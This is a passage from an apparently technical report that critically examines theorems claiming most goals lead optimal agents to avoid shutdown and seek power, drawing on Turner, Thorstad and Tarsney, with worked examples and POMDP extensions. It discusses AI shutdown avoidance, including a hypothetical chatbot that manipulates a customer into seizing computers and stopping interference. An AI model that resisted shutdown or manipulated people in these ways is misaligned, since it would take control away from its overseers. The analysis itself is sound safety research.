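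In the robot's case, the tendency holds even though the theorem does not apply. At γ = 1, fetching at once is worth 0.9 times the reward in Delivered plus 0.1 times the reward in Off. Blocking is worth the larger of the rewards in Delivered and Secured. With the values 10, 5 and 0, fetching at once is better in only one of the six arrangements, the one with 10 in Off and 5 in Delivered. With any three distinct values, it is better in at most two. The theorems' conditions are sufficient but not necessary for a tendency, so cases that do not meet them have to be calculated directly.

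The remaining failure concerns the link between POWER and behaviour. The action leading to more POWER can be optimal for only a minority of goals. Suppose a driver can enter a one-way street with three parking places at either the first place or the second, and can park at any place but never go back. As γ approaches 1, entering at the first place leaves three options and a POWER of 3/4, while entering at the second leaves two options and a POWER of 2/3. Yet in this limit entering at the first place is optimal for only the third of goals that make it the best place to park. For the other two thirds, it delays reaching the best place by a step.

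The fork condition fails here because the second and third places lie beyond both entrances. POWER also depends on how much value the agent can obtain, whereas the count depends only on which action is better, not by how much. "Most goals favour keeping options open" is therefore true at a fork but false as a general rule about POWER.

### Thorstad's two objections to the count

The objections so far concern the conditions of the theorems. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad accepts the proofs but asks what anyone can infer from them. He had already criticised such theorems in *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

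He first replaces the single shutdown state with a large network called Dreamland. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step, but it can never leave. All the states are harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so Turner and colleagues' theorem implies that entering it is optimal for most goals.

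In the small Pac-Man example, Death is the best state for a third of the variants when γ = 1 and the rewards are distinct. If Dreamland, a set of 98 connected sheep-counting states, replaces Death and the cherry and apple stay the same, the best of the 100 states is in Dreamland for 98 percent of the variants.

Thorstad presents this as a dilemma for defenders of the theorems. If they accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, then teaching agents about Dreamland would be an easy solution to the threat. They might instead argue that a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad finds this answer plausible, but it gives up the counting argument. If a large network of states can be worth no more to the agent than a single state, then representing shutdown as a single state is no reason to expect the agent to avoid it.

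The easy solution isn't really available. A robot that wants to deliver coffee has no use for Dreamland, and adding sheep-counting states to its world doesn't change its goal. The example is a problem for counting goals because the added states change the count a great deal without changing any particular agent's reasons.

The other half of the dilemma, in which all the Dreamland states must share one reward, is harder to answer. Permuting rewards then moves those states as a block, so Dreamland counts once, as shutdown did. But the outcomes in which the agent survives may also have to share rewards. If the position of the last uneaten dot in Pac-Man can't affect the reward, the game's thousands of endings reduce to a few, and the thousand-to-one bound shrinks accordingly. The count depends on which differences between states can affect the reward, and the theorems take that as given. They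 also assume that goals reward states, and goals that score whole histories can give a different count.

Thorstad's other objection is that permuted goals are "motivationally inert". He takes an eight-state environment from Turner and colleagues, with one shutdown state and two rooms, and an agent that gives shutdown a value of 3 and every other state a value of 2 or less. At γ = 1, shutdown is the sole best outcome for only 321 of the 1,680 distinct permutations of these values, or about 19 percent. But the agent maximises its actual values, which favour shutdown. The count is worrying only if slightly different training could easily have given the agent one of the other permutations.

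His counterexample is a person deciding whether to help an old lady across the street or rob her, who values these outcomes at 1 and −100. He doubts that a different upbringing could easily have swapped these values and made the person a robber. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 gives 24 ways to assign the values to the outcomes, of which 18 favour a crime, compared with one of two before. But adding possible crimes to the list doesn't make the person any more likely to commit one.

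This shows that the count can't be read as a probability for an agent whose goal came from a selective process. Thorstad also argues that a superintelligent agent would conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity, even if its moral learning or training data were far from perfect. His examples don't establish this prediction about training, because an agent can know what people value without pursuing it. The permutations aren't evidence for or against the prediction.

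### Replies: a count and a prior

Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They note that their use of "most" gives every member of an orbit equal weight, although people may be much more likely to specify some members than others. They expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking only when there is no prior information about it, and acknowledge that we have some, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may still be hard to find the members of the orbit that don't favour harmful power-seeking. This is plausible, but the theorems don't measure how hard it is.

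A preference for simple goals would not necessarily solve the problem either. Adding an instruction to swap certain states turns a program that computes a goal into one that computes its permuted variant. The variant need not be much more complex than the original, although describing the right swap takes more code in a complicated environment.

The count becomes a probability only with a further assumption about goals. Christian Tarsney supplies one in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, written in 2025 with Thorstad's earlier criticism in view. He wants to describe complete ignorance about an agent's final goals, and requires three things of the probability distribution over utility functions, which assign a value to each final outcome:

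- It is symmetric, so any assignment of values to outcomes is exactly as likely as each of its permutations.
- It is regular, so it gives a positive probability to every region of possible utility functions that has any volume.
- It gives a probability of zero to being indifferent among all outcomes, since an agent like that has no goals.

The first condition matters most. If all the variants in an orbit are equally likely, a majority of the variants also has a majority of the probability. Turner and colleagues use a special case when they draw every state's reward independently from the same distribution. Permuting the states leaves the resulting distribution over reward functions unchanged, so that distribution's orbit has one member and "for most" becomes an ordinary comparison of probabilities.

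Tarsney works with decision trees, which end in final outcomes and have no discounting. He proves that if the lotteries available from one position include a permuted copy of those available from another, an agent with random goals is at least as likely to choose the first position, though not necessarily more likely. In his example, going up gives chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 for outcomes 1, 2 and 3. Going down offers a choice between chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping outcomes 1 and 2 turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower two, so going down offers a permuted copy of the upper lottery plus another option. But the agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it prefers outcome 2, and these preferences are equally likely.

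If the outcomes are terminal states, the example also meets the conditions in Turner and colleagues' theorem 6.13 for the larger set to win the vote outright, because the extra lottery is strictly best for an agent that prefers outcome 2. Yet every orbit is tied. That part of the theorem therefore seems to need a further condition when transitions are random. The theorem's main claim, that the larger set never loses the vote, is unaffected.

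Symmetry is a reasonable way to represent knowing nothing about a goal. A symmetric prior is therefore not justified for Thorstad's old lady, because we know a good deal about how people acquire their values. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be even roughly random. He wants to identify a default tendency, and arguing from that tendency to danger requires further premises, including that developers can't confidently train it away.

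A symmetric prior doesn't resolve the Dreamland problem either. A symmetric prior over Death, Cherry and Apple makes Death best with a probability of 1/3, while one over the 98 sheep-counting states and the two fruits makes Dreamland best with a probability of 98 percent. Both priors represent ignorance of the agent's goal, but they start from different lists of outcomes, and ignorance of the goal can't determine which list is right.

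### What survives

Tarsney gives an argument for avoiding shutdown that doesn't rely on permutations. A destroyed agent is left with a single lottery over what the world does without it. With some idealisation, a surviving agent could produce the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival includes everything shutdown offers. If survival also offers anything more, then under Tarsney's assumptions an agent with random goals is strictly more likely to choose it than shutdown. Splitting the endings more finely doesn't reverse this, as long as the agent can still reproduce the effects of its absence by doing nothing. Dreamland isn't a counterexample, because its states are available only inside it.

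The idealisation can fail because other people may treat an idle machine differently from one that is off, and because a goal may give weight to the machine's being off in itself. When the outcomes include the robot's own final state, as in the coffee example, comparing Secured with Off still requires the permutation. But for goals that concern only the rest of the world, the idealisation supports the claim about shutdown better than counting endings in Pac-Man does.

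The theorems rebut LeCun and Zador's claim that a survival instinct has to come from evolution. These models include no instinct, yet at a suitable fork, staying on is optimal for at least half the goals in every orbit, counting ties. If an agent accepts shutdown at such a fork, it must be because of its particular goal. LeCun could accept that and reply that engineers will choose the goal, and the count doesn't refute this reply.

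The numbers are much less certain than the finding that most goals favour keeping options open, and even that finding depends on listing outcomes so that being off counts as fewer possibilities than being on. Turner and colleagues go beyond a count of permuted goals when they write that agents maximising average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". They label as a conjecture their further claim that farsighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

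Turner later criticised this work more harshly than most of his critics did. In a May 2023 note on *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, he called the paper's narrow technical claims correct but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because real policies aren't optimal and reward functions aren't goals.

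## Choosing the states and what the goal is about

A count of goals depends on which final states the modeller lists and on whether a goal can reward the final state, the whole course of events, or the agent's own actions. Turner built a small environment in which the same first move looks almost always bad, usually bad, or neutral, depending on what goals can reward.

### The pixel environment

The agent sees a black-and-white image, here 2 pixels by 2, and at each step it picks one pixel to flip. All four pixels start white. If its first action is to flip pixel 1, the agent "dies": the image freezes, and its later actions have no effect. After any other first action, it stays in control for the whole 50-action episode. For most goals, is it better to start with pixel 2 than with pixel 1?

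For the numbers below, one image follows each action and the starting image doesn't count, so there are 49 free choices after the first action. If the starting image were the first of the 50 images, there would be 48 free choices, and the largest numbers below would be a quarter of their size.

**Goals over states.** To treat this as an MDP, the state has to include the image, the step number and whether the agent is alive. The states at the last step are terminal, and the agent maximises average reward, so only the final state matters. Dying leads to one final state. Turner counts 16 for survival, one per possible image, but his rules seem to allow only eight, because every action flips exactly one pixel and so the number of black pixels must be even after 50 flips. (An option to leave the image unchanged would make the other eight reachable.) Swapping the death state with each of the eight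 survival states gives eight copies, so if all the rewards differ, dying is best for one variant in nine, or one in 17 with Turner's count.

**Goals over observation histories.** A goal can instead assign a utility to the complete sequence of 50 images. Turner realised that his theorems do not require an MDP. They apply to any agent that compares finite sets of lotteries over outcomes and maximises expected utility, and a whole history can be an outcome. Dying still leads to a single history. Starting with pixel 2 leads to 4⁴⁹ histories, or about 3.2 × 10²⁹, because each flip shows up in the next image, so different choices always produce different sequences. Each one is a copy of the death history, so the n-to-one bound applies with n = 4⁴⁹.

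**Goals over actions and observations.** If the history also records which pixel the agent picked, dying leads to 4⁴⁹ histories, just as surviving does. A dead agent's picks don't change the image, but they still distinguish one history from another. A permutation can then swap the two sets of histories. It turns every goal that favours pixel 1 into one that favours pixel 2, and vice versa, so equally many goals favour each pixel.

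A coarser goal ties as well. If it can reward only being alive or being dead, there is one outcome on each side.

| What the goal scores | Outcomes after pixel 1 | Outcomes after pixel 2 | Share of variants favouring pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive or dead | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Final state | 1 | 8 | 8/9 |
| Sequence of images | 1 | 3.2 × 10²⁹ | all but about 1 in 3.2 × 10²⁹ |
| Actions and images | 3.2 × 10²⁹ | 3.2 × 10²⁹ | 1/2 |

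The shares assume that no two outcomes have the same value.

The gap between the second and third rows comes from the length of the episode. If the episode has two actions, starting with pixel 2 leaves four possible final images and four histories. With three actions, it leaves seven images and 16 histories. With four or more, there are eight possible final images, but each further action multiplies the number of histories by four. A 100 by 100 image and 50 steps would give 10¹⁹⁶ histories.

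The same counting argument applies to a partial loss of control. Suppose pixel 1 doesn't kill the agent but restricts it to two of the four pixels from then on. The restricted agent has 2⁴⁹ possible histories, about 5.6 × 10¹⁴, and the histories available without the restriction contain 2⁴⁹ separate copies of that set. Among goals over image sequences, those best achieved by keeping full control therefore outnumber those best achieved by accepting the restriction by at least 5.6 × 10¹⁴ to one.

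In this environment, the share of goals favouring survival was already 89 percent, so it could rise by only 11 points. These ratios make the difference look bigger than it is, and Turner took their size to suggest that a randomly chosen goal over observation histories might be far more dangerous than a randomly chosen reward function. The step from the third row to the fourth matters much more, even though the two cases differ very little. If a corner of the screen showed the agent's last pick, even after death, goals over images would become goals over actions too, and the tendency to favour survival would vanish.

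In a computer chess experiment, programmers gave an engine an evaluation function that assigned a random value to every position, then let versions with different search depths play each other. The deeper searchers consistently won, a result known as the Beal effect. A move that leaves more positions within reach is more likely to lead to one with an extreme value, so the deeper engine kept its pieces mobile, which is also good strategy in chess. The effect illustrates the second row of the table in actual play, with goals that are random and defined over positions.

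### Grouping and splitting outcomes

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney objects that the earlier theorems assume an agent that maximises a discounted sum of separate rewards for each time step, which limits how well they can support a claim about a wide range of goals. His decision trees avoid that assumption and can represent all four rows of the table, but the modeller still has to list the outcomes. If the outcomes are histories that include actions, the two first moves lead to sets of outcomes that are permuted copies of each other, and an agent with random goals is equally likely to choose either move.

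Nobody writes a reward function by choosing a separate number for each of a trillion states, and Turner later studied goals that depend only on certain features. In one example, the agent can go left to two squares that both show a triangle, or right to three squares that show only circles and stars. If every square has its own reward, going right is best for three in five variants of the reward function. If the reward depends only on the shape, going right is best for two in three, because the two triangle squares now share one reward. Grouping outcomes can strengthen the tendency, but grouping them into alive and dead removed it in the pixel environment.

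Some choices of features also give no overall answer about which direction is best for most reward functions. Let the reward be a weighted sum of the agent's two coordinates, with squares at (−1, 0) and (−1, −1) on the left and at (1, 0) and (1, 1) on the right. With weights 1 and 2, going right is best, and swapping the weights doesn't change that. With weights −1 and −2, going left is best in either order. The best direction is the same throughout each orbit but differs between the two, so it is more useful to ask which signs a designer is likely to choose.

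Random detail that nobody cares about can also stop the theorem from applying. Suppose the first flip also lights a lamp, in one of two colours at random after pixel 1 and in one of three after pixel 2. Every policy that starts with pixel 1 now gives a lottery over two histories, and every policy that starts with pixel 2 gives one over three. No permutation turns one kind of lottery into the other, so the theorem no longer applies, even though the agent's control over the image hasn't changed. If the goal doesn't depend on the lamp, the permutations exist again and the theorem applies.

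### Unrolling an MDP into a tree

A commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety research, raised the tie in the last row of the table as an objection to POWER. If any MDP is given a recorder that writes each action into the state and affects nothing else, two different sequences of actions can never end in the same state. If the transitions are deterministic, the diagram of states becomes a regular tree, with the same number of branches at every state. If each state's reward is also an independent draw from the same distribution, every state has an identical tree ahead of it and therefore the same POWER.

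The coffee robot shows what happens to shutdown. Without the recorder, Off has a POWER of 1/2 and Secured has 2/3. With it, "Off, then Fetch" and "Off, then Block" are different states, each with its own reward. A robot that has been shut down can "choose" the better of two fresh rewards at every step, which earns it 2/3 on average even without planning ahead. Its POWER is therefore at least 2/3, and exactly equal to that of Secured. (The log grows for ever, so the model is no longer finite, but discounted totals still make sense.)

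The commenter argued that a recorder with no influence on anything can't make a robot less likely to resist shutdown. If adding the recorder changes the measure's result, the measure must depend on something other than instrumental convergence.

Turner accepted the calculation but not the conclusion. None of the original reward functions depend on the log, so the same behaviour remains optimal for them in the new model, and the tendency to avoid shutdown persists. Drawing an independent reward for every logged state produces a different set of goals, and in almost all of them the reward depends on the log itself. Any behaviour, even constant twitching, maximises some goal of this kind, such as one that gives a score of 1 to action histories in which the agent always followed that behaviour and 0 to all others.

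He also thought that including the recorder was cheating, since it keeps logging the choices of an agent that has been blown up. A security camera in the room wouldn't do that, because a dead agent can't affect the video. The commenter replied that the argument works without a special device, as long as someone could work out the agent's full action history from any state it can reach. This is true in any deterministic environment with reversible dynamics where different actions have different effects. As for death, the agent might be sealed in a box, where it can still move things around but can't affect anything outside.

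These are different cases, and I don't think one answer covers both.

A robot that is off makes no choices. The model includes branches after shutdown only because every state in an MDP must have actions, so Turner is right to discount them. An agent in a sealed box does make choices, and they leave traces. Like Thorstad's Dreamland, the box allows many different outcomes that hardly anyone would build a machine to care about, and only an assumption about goals can rule them out.

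### A chatbot made of text

The same two people argued about a chatbot that works as a salesperson. Suppose the state is all the text the chatbot and the customer have written so far, including messages the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the window. The states again form a regular tree. Nothing the chatbot writes can widen or narrow its choice of next message, so every state has the same POWER, and most goals favour no particular kind of message.

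The commenter doubted this of a capable system. If the reward is the money the customer pays, the best message might manipulate the customer into starting a process that takes over computers, pays the company trillions and stops anyone from interfering. Turner answered that this was only one reward function, while instrumental convergence is a claim about most of them. The model is equivalent to one in which the agent writes a string into slot 1, then slot 2, and so on, and nobody would expect a typical goal about what the slots contain to favour world domination.

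They had different models in mind. The commenter imagined a state that gives the position of every atom on an Earth-like planet, with the chatbot's text appearing there by magic at each step. Turner replied that the chatbot still can't lose its ability to act, because the text keeps appearing whatever people do. If the model lets people cut the chatbot off, the tree is no longer regular and the usual reasons to avoid shutdown apply again.

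Turner is right about the text-only model, but the result gives us little reason to think that a deployed chatbot wouldn't seek power. The model leaves out the off switch, and a company would choose a goal like revenue rather than draw one at random from all possible goals over text.

### Does the interface settle the model?

If a change of description can reverse the theorems' conclusion, the theorems might seem to depend on the modeller's taste. The same commenter had raised this objection earlier, arguing that what looks like one state might be a million states that merely seem alike to us. Turner once agreed but later changed his mind. Engineers who build an agent decide what it receives as input and what it can output. In Pac-Man, these might be screens of the game and joystick moves. These inputs and outputs, together with the rules of the game, determine the MDP, provided that the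 next screen depends only on the present screen and the move.

On this view, the statement that the game-over screen is "5 googolplex" different states (a googolplex is 10 to the power of 10¹⁰⁰) is a false factual claim about the encoding. Turner conceded that if it were true, and the reward function could assign them all different rewards, optimal policies would tend to make the agent die immediately.

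That concession also depends on the agent being able to choose among the new states, as it can in Dreamland. Suppose instead that death in Pac-Man leads to one of k states, picked at random with equal odds. At γ = 1, with two fruits and independent rewards drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, dying is then worth the average of k rewards. The probability that dying is best falls from 1/3 to 1/4 + 1/(12k), which is about 25 percent for k = 98, compared with 98 percent for Dreamland's 98 states.

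Another commenter accepted that an interface fixes the model but objected that choosing the interface is itself a modelling decision. Pac-Man could be modelled with just three states: the start, death by the red ghost, and living happily ever after. Going right would then lead to only one ending, as going left does, so it would no longer count as seeking power. The commenter still saw limits on the choice. An agent needs enough states to play well, which rules out the three-state model, and a usable model can't have too many, which rules out models with googolplexes of states. The reasonable models in between would probably give the same results about power-seeking.

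Turner replied that he was making a prediction about the agents people will build. His prediction combines facts about the environment with beliefs about which designs engineers will choose and which reward functions they will use with each. That seems a fair answer for a particular system, since we can inspect its inputs and outputs. For a future system, the uncertainty shifts from the model to the forecast. Turner thought it plausible that the choice of interface would make little difference in practice, but said he wasn't yet claiming it.

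Shutdown fits this account badly. A robot's camera delivers no picture of the robot being off, so the modeller has to decide by hand whether Off is one state or many, and what happens there. The commenter raised a version of this problem by asking what the transition function looks like once the computer running the agent is down, and neither of them resolved it. Most camera inputs also violate the condition that the next input depends only on the present one, and an agent that can't see the state needs a different analysis.

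### Whether simple goals restore the tendency

An interface determines which goals are possible, but not how likely each one is. The first commenter proposed weighting each reward function by the chance that anyone will encounter an AI system pursuing it, and suspected that this would favour goals with short descriptions. A simplicity prior favours such goals by halving a goal's probability for every extra bit in the shortest program that computes it.

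This could break the tie in the pixel environment. Giving a separate score to every action history, even just 0 or 1, takes more than 10²⁹ bits, while doing the same for the nine final states takes nine bits. Suppose half the probability goes to goals over final states and half to goals over action histories, with symmetry inside each group. Starting with pixel 2 is then better with probability ½ × 8/9 + ½ × 1/2, or about 69 percent. Under these assumptions, any positive weight on final states produces a majority for survival.

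Turner wasn't convinced that simplicity would produce this tendency. Some goals about actions are very short, such as "flip pixel 3 at step 20", and there is one for every pixel and every step. He still expected the tendency to exist in practice, because the goals people want to give an agent are structured and mostly concern the world. What designers want seems a better reason to expect the tendency than program length. Symmetry inside the groups is also doubtful under a simplicity prior, since "be dead" is about as short as any goal.

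Turner did turn the earlier point about adding a swap to a goal's program into a bound. If the theorems' conditions hold and the swap adds at most k bits, then

$$P(\text{power-seeking goals})\ \ge\ 2^{-k}\,P(\text{goals that favour the other option}).$$

With k = 15, the guarantee is one part in about 33,000. He considered the bound very loose because it counts only one route to each power-seeking goal. But a commenter on a related result estimated that the code for finding the right swap would take well over 100 bits even in a simple environment, which would reduce the guarantee to less than one part in 10³⁰. The theorem rules out a probability of zero, but it does not come close to showing that most simple goals favour power.

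Short goals about actions can also be useful to a designer. One proposal gives a history a score of 0 if the agent ever disables its off switch, and otherwise a positive score that depends on the last state. With that goal, the coffee robot never disables its switch. But the rule covers only that act, so a robot with another way to evade shutdown could still use it. The designer would rather reward the robot when people could switch it off if they tried. However, if nobody presses the switch during an episode, the history may not show whether pressing it would have worked.

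### Checking a verdict

An analyst can find out how much a verdict owes to the description by running the count more than once:

1. Write down what the agent receives and what it can output, and mark every state that the modeller added by hand. Off will usually be one of them.
2. Split some endings and merge others. For each split, note whether the agent can choose among the new states or chance does. For the coffee robot, merging Delivered and Secured leaves a goal that can only tell Off from everything else, and the vote on blocking becomes a tie.
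3. Repeat the count for goals over features, final states, observation histories and action histories. If the tendency appears only for one kind, say why the system's goal should be of that kind.
4. Check whether the agent's actions still make a difference to the state after shutdown. If they do, find out whether anything physical corresponds to them or the bookkeeping created them.
5. Replace equal weights with the goals that a designer might plausibly write for this system, including the likely mistakes.

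Researchers should report the state descriptions under which the result held and those under which it failed. The claim that "most goals favour avoiding shutdown" is incomplete without an account of what the goals are about.

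## Replacing states with beliefs when the agent cannot see everything

The counts so far assume that the agent always knows which state it is in. A robot with a camera usually doesn't, because many situations produce the same picture. Turner and colleagues proved their theorems for agents that see the full state. It is unclear whether the theorems still apply in a POMDP, and whether most goals still favour keeping options open where they don't.

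### The belief MDP

The standard method turns the POMDP into an MDP whose states are beliefs. The agent can't see where it is, but it does know what it believes, so nothing in the new model is hidden. MIT's slides build the belief MDP from the parts of the POMDP:

1. A state of the new model is a belief b, which gives one probability for each hidden state.
2. The actions stay the same.
3. The reward for a belief is the average reward of the hidden states, weighted by their probabilities:

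$$R'(b)=\sum_s b(s)\,R(s).$$

4. After each action, chance picks an observation, and the update rule from the background section turns the old belief into a new one. The probability of observation o after action a is

$$P(o\mid b,a)=\sum_{s'}O(s',a,o)\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s).$$

If several observations lead to the same new belief, their probabilities add up.

Suppose the coffee robot has a third action, Listen, which takes one step and gives another microphone reading while the human stays put. If the robot's belief that the human is standing by the switch is 0.5, Listen moves it to 0.85 or 0.15 with equal probability. From 0.85, Listen moves it to about 0.97 with probability 0.745 and back to 0.5 with probability 0.255. The average of those two beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.85. In general, a reading can raise or lower the belief, but the expected change is zero.

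With two possible hidden states, the beliefs fill the line from 0 to 1, and with three they fill a triangle. A POMDP is therefore equivalent to an MDP with a continuum of states, as Krishnamurthy (2015) explains in *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*.

The coffee robot can't reach every belief on the line. If it starts at 0.5, its belief depends only on how many more reports of footsteps than of silence it has heard, so n readings can lead to n + 1 different beliefs. But the number of readings has no limit. An excess of three reports of footsteps gives a belief of 0.995, an excess of four gives 0.999, and further reports of footsteps bring the belief closer to 1 without ever reaching it. The belief MDP therefore has infinitely many reachable states, even with only two places where the human might be.

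The optimal policy can be simple even when there are infinitely many possible beliefs. At γ = 0.95, the coffee robot should fetch when p is below 1/4 and block when p is above 1/4. Krishnamurthy looks for general conditions under which the best action changes in only one direction as the belief rises. Such conditions would make the brute-force computation unnecessary.

### Why options become lotteries

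The robot would get the most coffee by fetching if the human is away and blocking if the human is there, but it can't follow that policy because it can't see whether the human is there. It can only choose a plan that depends on what it hears, and each plan gives a lottery over the final states. From a belief of 0.5, fetching at once ends in Off with probability 0.1. If the robot gets a reading first, then blocks after footsteps and fetches after silence, it ends in Off with probability 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.015.

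In general, the visit distribution of a plan π from a belief is the average of its visit distributions from the hidden states:

$$\mathbf{f}^{\pi,b}=\sum_s b(s)\,\mathbf{f}^{\pi,s}.$$

The plan's value is still this list multiplied by the rewards, entry by entry. Randomness in an MDP can also turn an option into a lottery, as it did when the robot fetched in the original example. In a POMDP, the agent's ignorance has the same effect even if the world is deterministic.

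The earlier theorems do not apply directly to the belief MDP, even though it is an MDP. It has infinitely many states, and the theorems permute rewards freely among states, whereas the rewards of beliefs depend on one another. If outcome x has reward 1 and outcome y has reward 0, a 50/50 belief between them must have reward 1/2. Swapping that reward with the reward for being certain of x would give the 50/50 belief a higher reward than certainty of either outcome. Only an agent with a goal about its own beliefs could have such a reward function. To count goals about the world, we have to permute the rewards of the hidden states and check whether the resulting lotteries match.

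### The nine-state example and theorem A.13

An unpublished note on the web describes a POMDP with nine states: a start, two intermediate states, s₁ and s₂, and six terminal states in three pairs, (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and (x₃, y₃). The agent has two actions and only one observation, so it learns nothing from observing. Chance affects the hidden state, but each action takes the agent from one belief to another with certainty.

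Suppose the agent can choose between the first and second pairs from s₁, while s₂ leads to the third pair whatever it does. Chance then picks the x of the pair with probability 0.7 and the y with probability 0.3. The agent has three lotteries to choose from, and two of them require going to s₁. Swapping x₁ with x₃ and y₁ with y₃ turns the third lottery into the first, and a similar swap turns it into the second. The agent can't guarantee any particular ending, but the lotteries all have the same two probabilities, so the counting argument applies to them as it did to guaranteed outcomes.

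The note relies on theorem A.13 in a draft by Turner. A theorem with that number appears in the published appendix of Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. Let C be the set of lotteries available to the agent, and let A and B be two sets of lotteries within C. The theorem has three conditions:

- B contains n copies of A. A separate swap of outcomes produces each copy and leaves the other copies unchanged.
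- Each of these swaps leaves C unchanged as a set.
- The probability that the agent chooses from a given set depends only on the expected utilities of the lotteries in that set and in C.

Then, in every orbit, the variants of the utility function that make the agent more likely to choose from B than from A outnumber those that do the opposite by at least n to one.

Relabelling the outcomes in a lottery and in the utility function together doesn't change any expected utility. The swap also leaves C unchanged, so an agent with the swapped utility function chooses the copy of A with the same probability as an agent with the original function chooses A. The copy lies inside B, so the agent with the swapped function chooses from B with at least that probability. The rest of the proof is the earlier counting argument for n copies. The proof doesn't assume anything about what the agent can see.

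In the example, A contains the lottery beyond s₂ and B contains the two lotteries beyond s₁, so n is 2 and all the conditions hold. Therefore, at least twice as many variants favour going to s₁ as going to s₂.

That conclusion depends on counting only the final outcomes. If goals can also reward s₁ and s₂, each option is a whole visit distribution, and the swaps have to exchange s₁ with s₂ as well. Exchanging them turns the route through s₁ to the second pair into a route through s₂ to that pair, and no such route exists. The swap therefore no longer leaves C unchanged, and theorem A.13 does not apply. A simple majority still holds, because a swap still reverses every strict preference for s₂. The two-to-one majority may not hold, because the note allows any discount rate strictly between 0 and 1. At low rates, the choice depends almost entirely on which intermediate state has the higher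 reward, and the variants split about evenly.

The example also understates how much an agent can lose by not seeing everything. In this layout, the agent has no decisions left to make after the random outcome, so seeing everything would not help it. The note illustrates that matching lotteries are enough for the power-seeking tendency, but a test of partial observability needs an agent that could use the missing information.

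### A room with two exits

The following example is original to this report. An agent chooses between a known outcome z and a room with two exits. One exit leads to x and the other to y, with both arrangements equally likely. When the agent enters the room, a signal indicates which exit leads to x. The signal is correct with probability q, which ranges from 1/2, where the signal is useless, to 1. All three outcomes are terminal, and γ is 1, so the extra step in the room does not reduce the value of reaching x or y.

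The agent's best plan in the room is to take the exit that the signal assigns to its preferred outcome. If M is the higher of the rewards in x and y and m is the lower, the room is worth qM + (1−q)m. With independent uniform rewards, M averages 2/3 and m averages 1/3, so

$$\mathrm{POWER}(\text{room})=\frac{2q}{3}+\frac{1-q}{3}=\frac{1+q}{3}.$$

The share of goals for which the room is worth more than z equals the room's POWER. The reward of z is also uniform, so the chance that it falls below any value v between 0 and 1 is v. The chance that it falls below the room's value is therefore the average of that value, (1+q)/3. A useless signal gives the room a POWER of 1/2, the same as z, and a perfect signal gives it 2/3.

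The orbits give a less orderly result. Let the three rewards be a, b and c, in rising order. If z has the lowest reward, the room is better, and if z has the highest, z is better. Each of these cases covers two of the six permutations. In the remaining two, z has the middle reward b, and the room offers c with probability q and a otherwise. The room is then better if

$$q>\frac{b-a}{c-a}.$$

The room therefore wins in four of the six permutations when q is above this threshold, and in only two when it is below. (At the threshold itself, two permutations are ties.)

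| Accuracy q | POWER of the room, and share of uniform goals favouring it | Variants of (0, 1, 10) favouring the room | Variants of (0, 9, 10) favouring the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| 0.85 | 0.617 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| 0.95 | 0.650 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

With rewards of 0, 1 and 10, gambling on the room is usually sensible even with a useless signal, because the best outcome is worth much more than the middle one. With rewards of 0, 9 and 10, the agent has little to gain over the middle outcome and a lot to lose. The spacing of the rewards matters because the agent is choosing between lotteries. If it could choose x or y with certainty, only the order of the rewards would matter, and both sets would give the same count.

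"For most" requires the room to do at least as well as z in every orbit, so the orbit of (0, 9, 10) is enough to break the guarantee at q = 0.85. The orbit of (0, 1, 10) rules out the opposite claim, that z is better for most goals. The guarantee fails at every accuracy below 1. Even if the signal is right 99.9 percent of the time, the rewards 0, 9,995 and 10,000 give z a majority. Yet the tendency the guarantee was supposed to capture has hardly changed at that accuracy, since the share of uniform goals favouring the room is only 0.0003 below its maximum.

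The guarantee fails because no permutation turns a sure outcome into a lottery, which is also why theorem 6.13 did not apply to the original coffee robot. Option z gives one outcome with probability 1, but when q is below 1, every plan in the room gives both x and y a nonzero probability.

More exits make this worse. Suppose a thousand unlabelled exits lead to a thousand different outcomes. Whichever exit the agent takes, it gets each outcome with probability 1/1,000, so with uniform rewards the room has a POWER of only 1/2. With labels, it would be 1,000/1,001. Now take a goal that gives a reward of 0 to one outcome and 1 to all the others, including z. Of its 1,001 variants, z is the better choice in 1,000, because it is certain to give a reward of 1 and the room isn't. The remaining variant gives the 0 to z. This reverses the original thousand-to-one majority in favour of the room. A goal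 that gives 1 to a single outcome and 0 to the rest restores it. Outcomes therefore count as options only to the extent that the agent can tell which action leads to which outcome.

Uncertainty weakens the result less when it affects both options. If staying out instead gives z with probability q and a fourth outcome, w, otherwise, then swapping x with z and y with w turns this lottery into one that the agent can get in the room. The same swap turns any goal that strictly favors staying out into one that strictly favors the room, so the room is at least as good for most goals at every q.

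Whether shutdown is like the sure outcome or the lottery depends on what the goal is about. If the goal is about the agent's own condition, being off is much more predictable than staying on in a poorly understood world, and the guarantee can fail. If it is about the rest of the world, what happens after shutdown is also uncertain. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* argues that a surviving agent can reproduce the effects of its absence by doing nothing. For goals about the rest of the world, this argument still works when the state is hidden. The agent can do nothing regardless of its sensor readings, so the argument doesn't require shutdown and survival to have lotteries of the same shape. It still relies on the idealisation that people treat an idle agent like one that is off.

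### Information as a resource

In the room example, a better signal increases the agent's POWER without adding any exits. Informal lists of things that help with almost any goal already included information, and Tarsney describes it as clearly a way of increasing an agent's power to achieve its goals. In a POMDP, this claim can be proved, and when the agent gives up nothing to get the information, it is stronger than the claims about shutdown.

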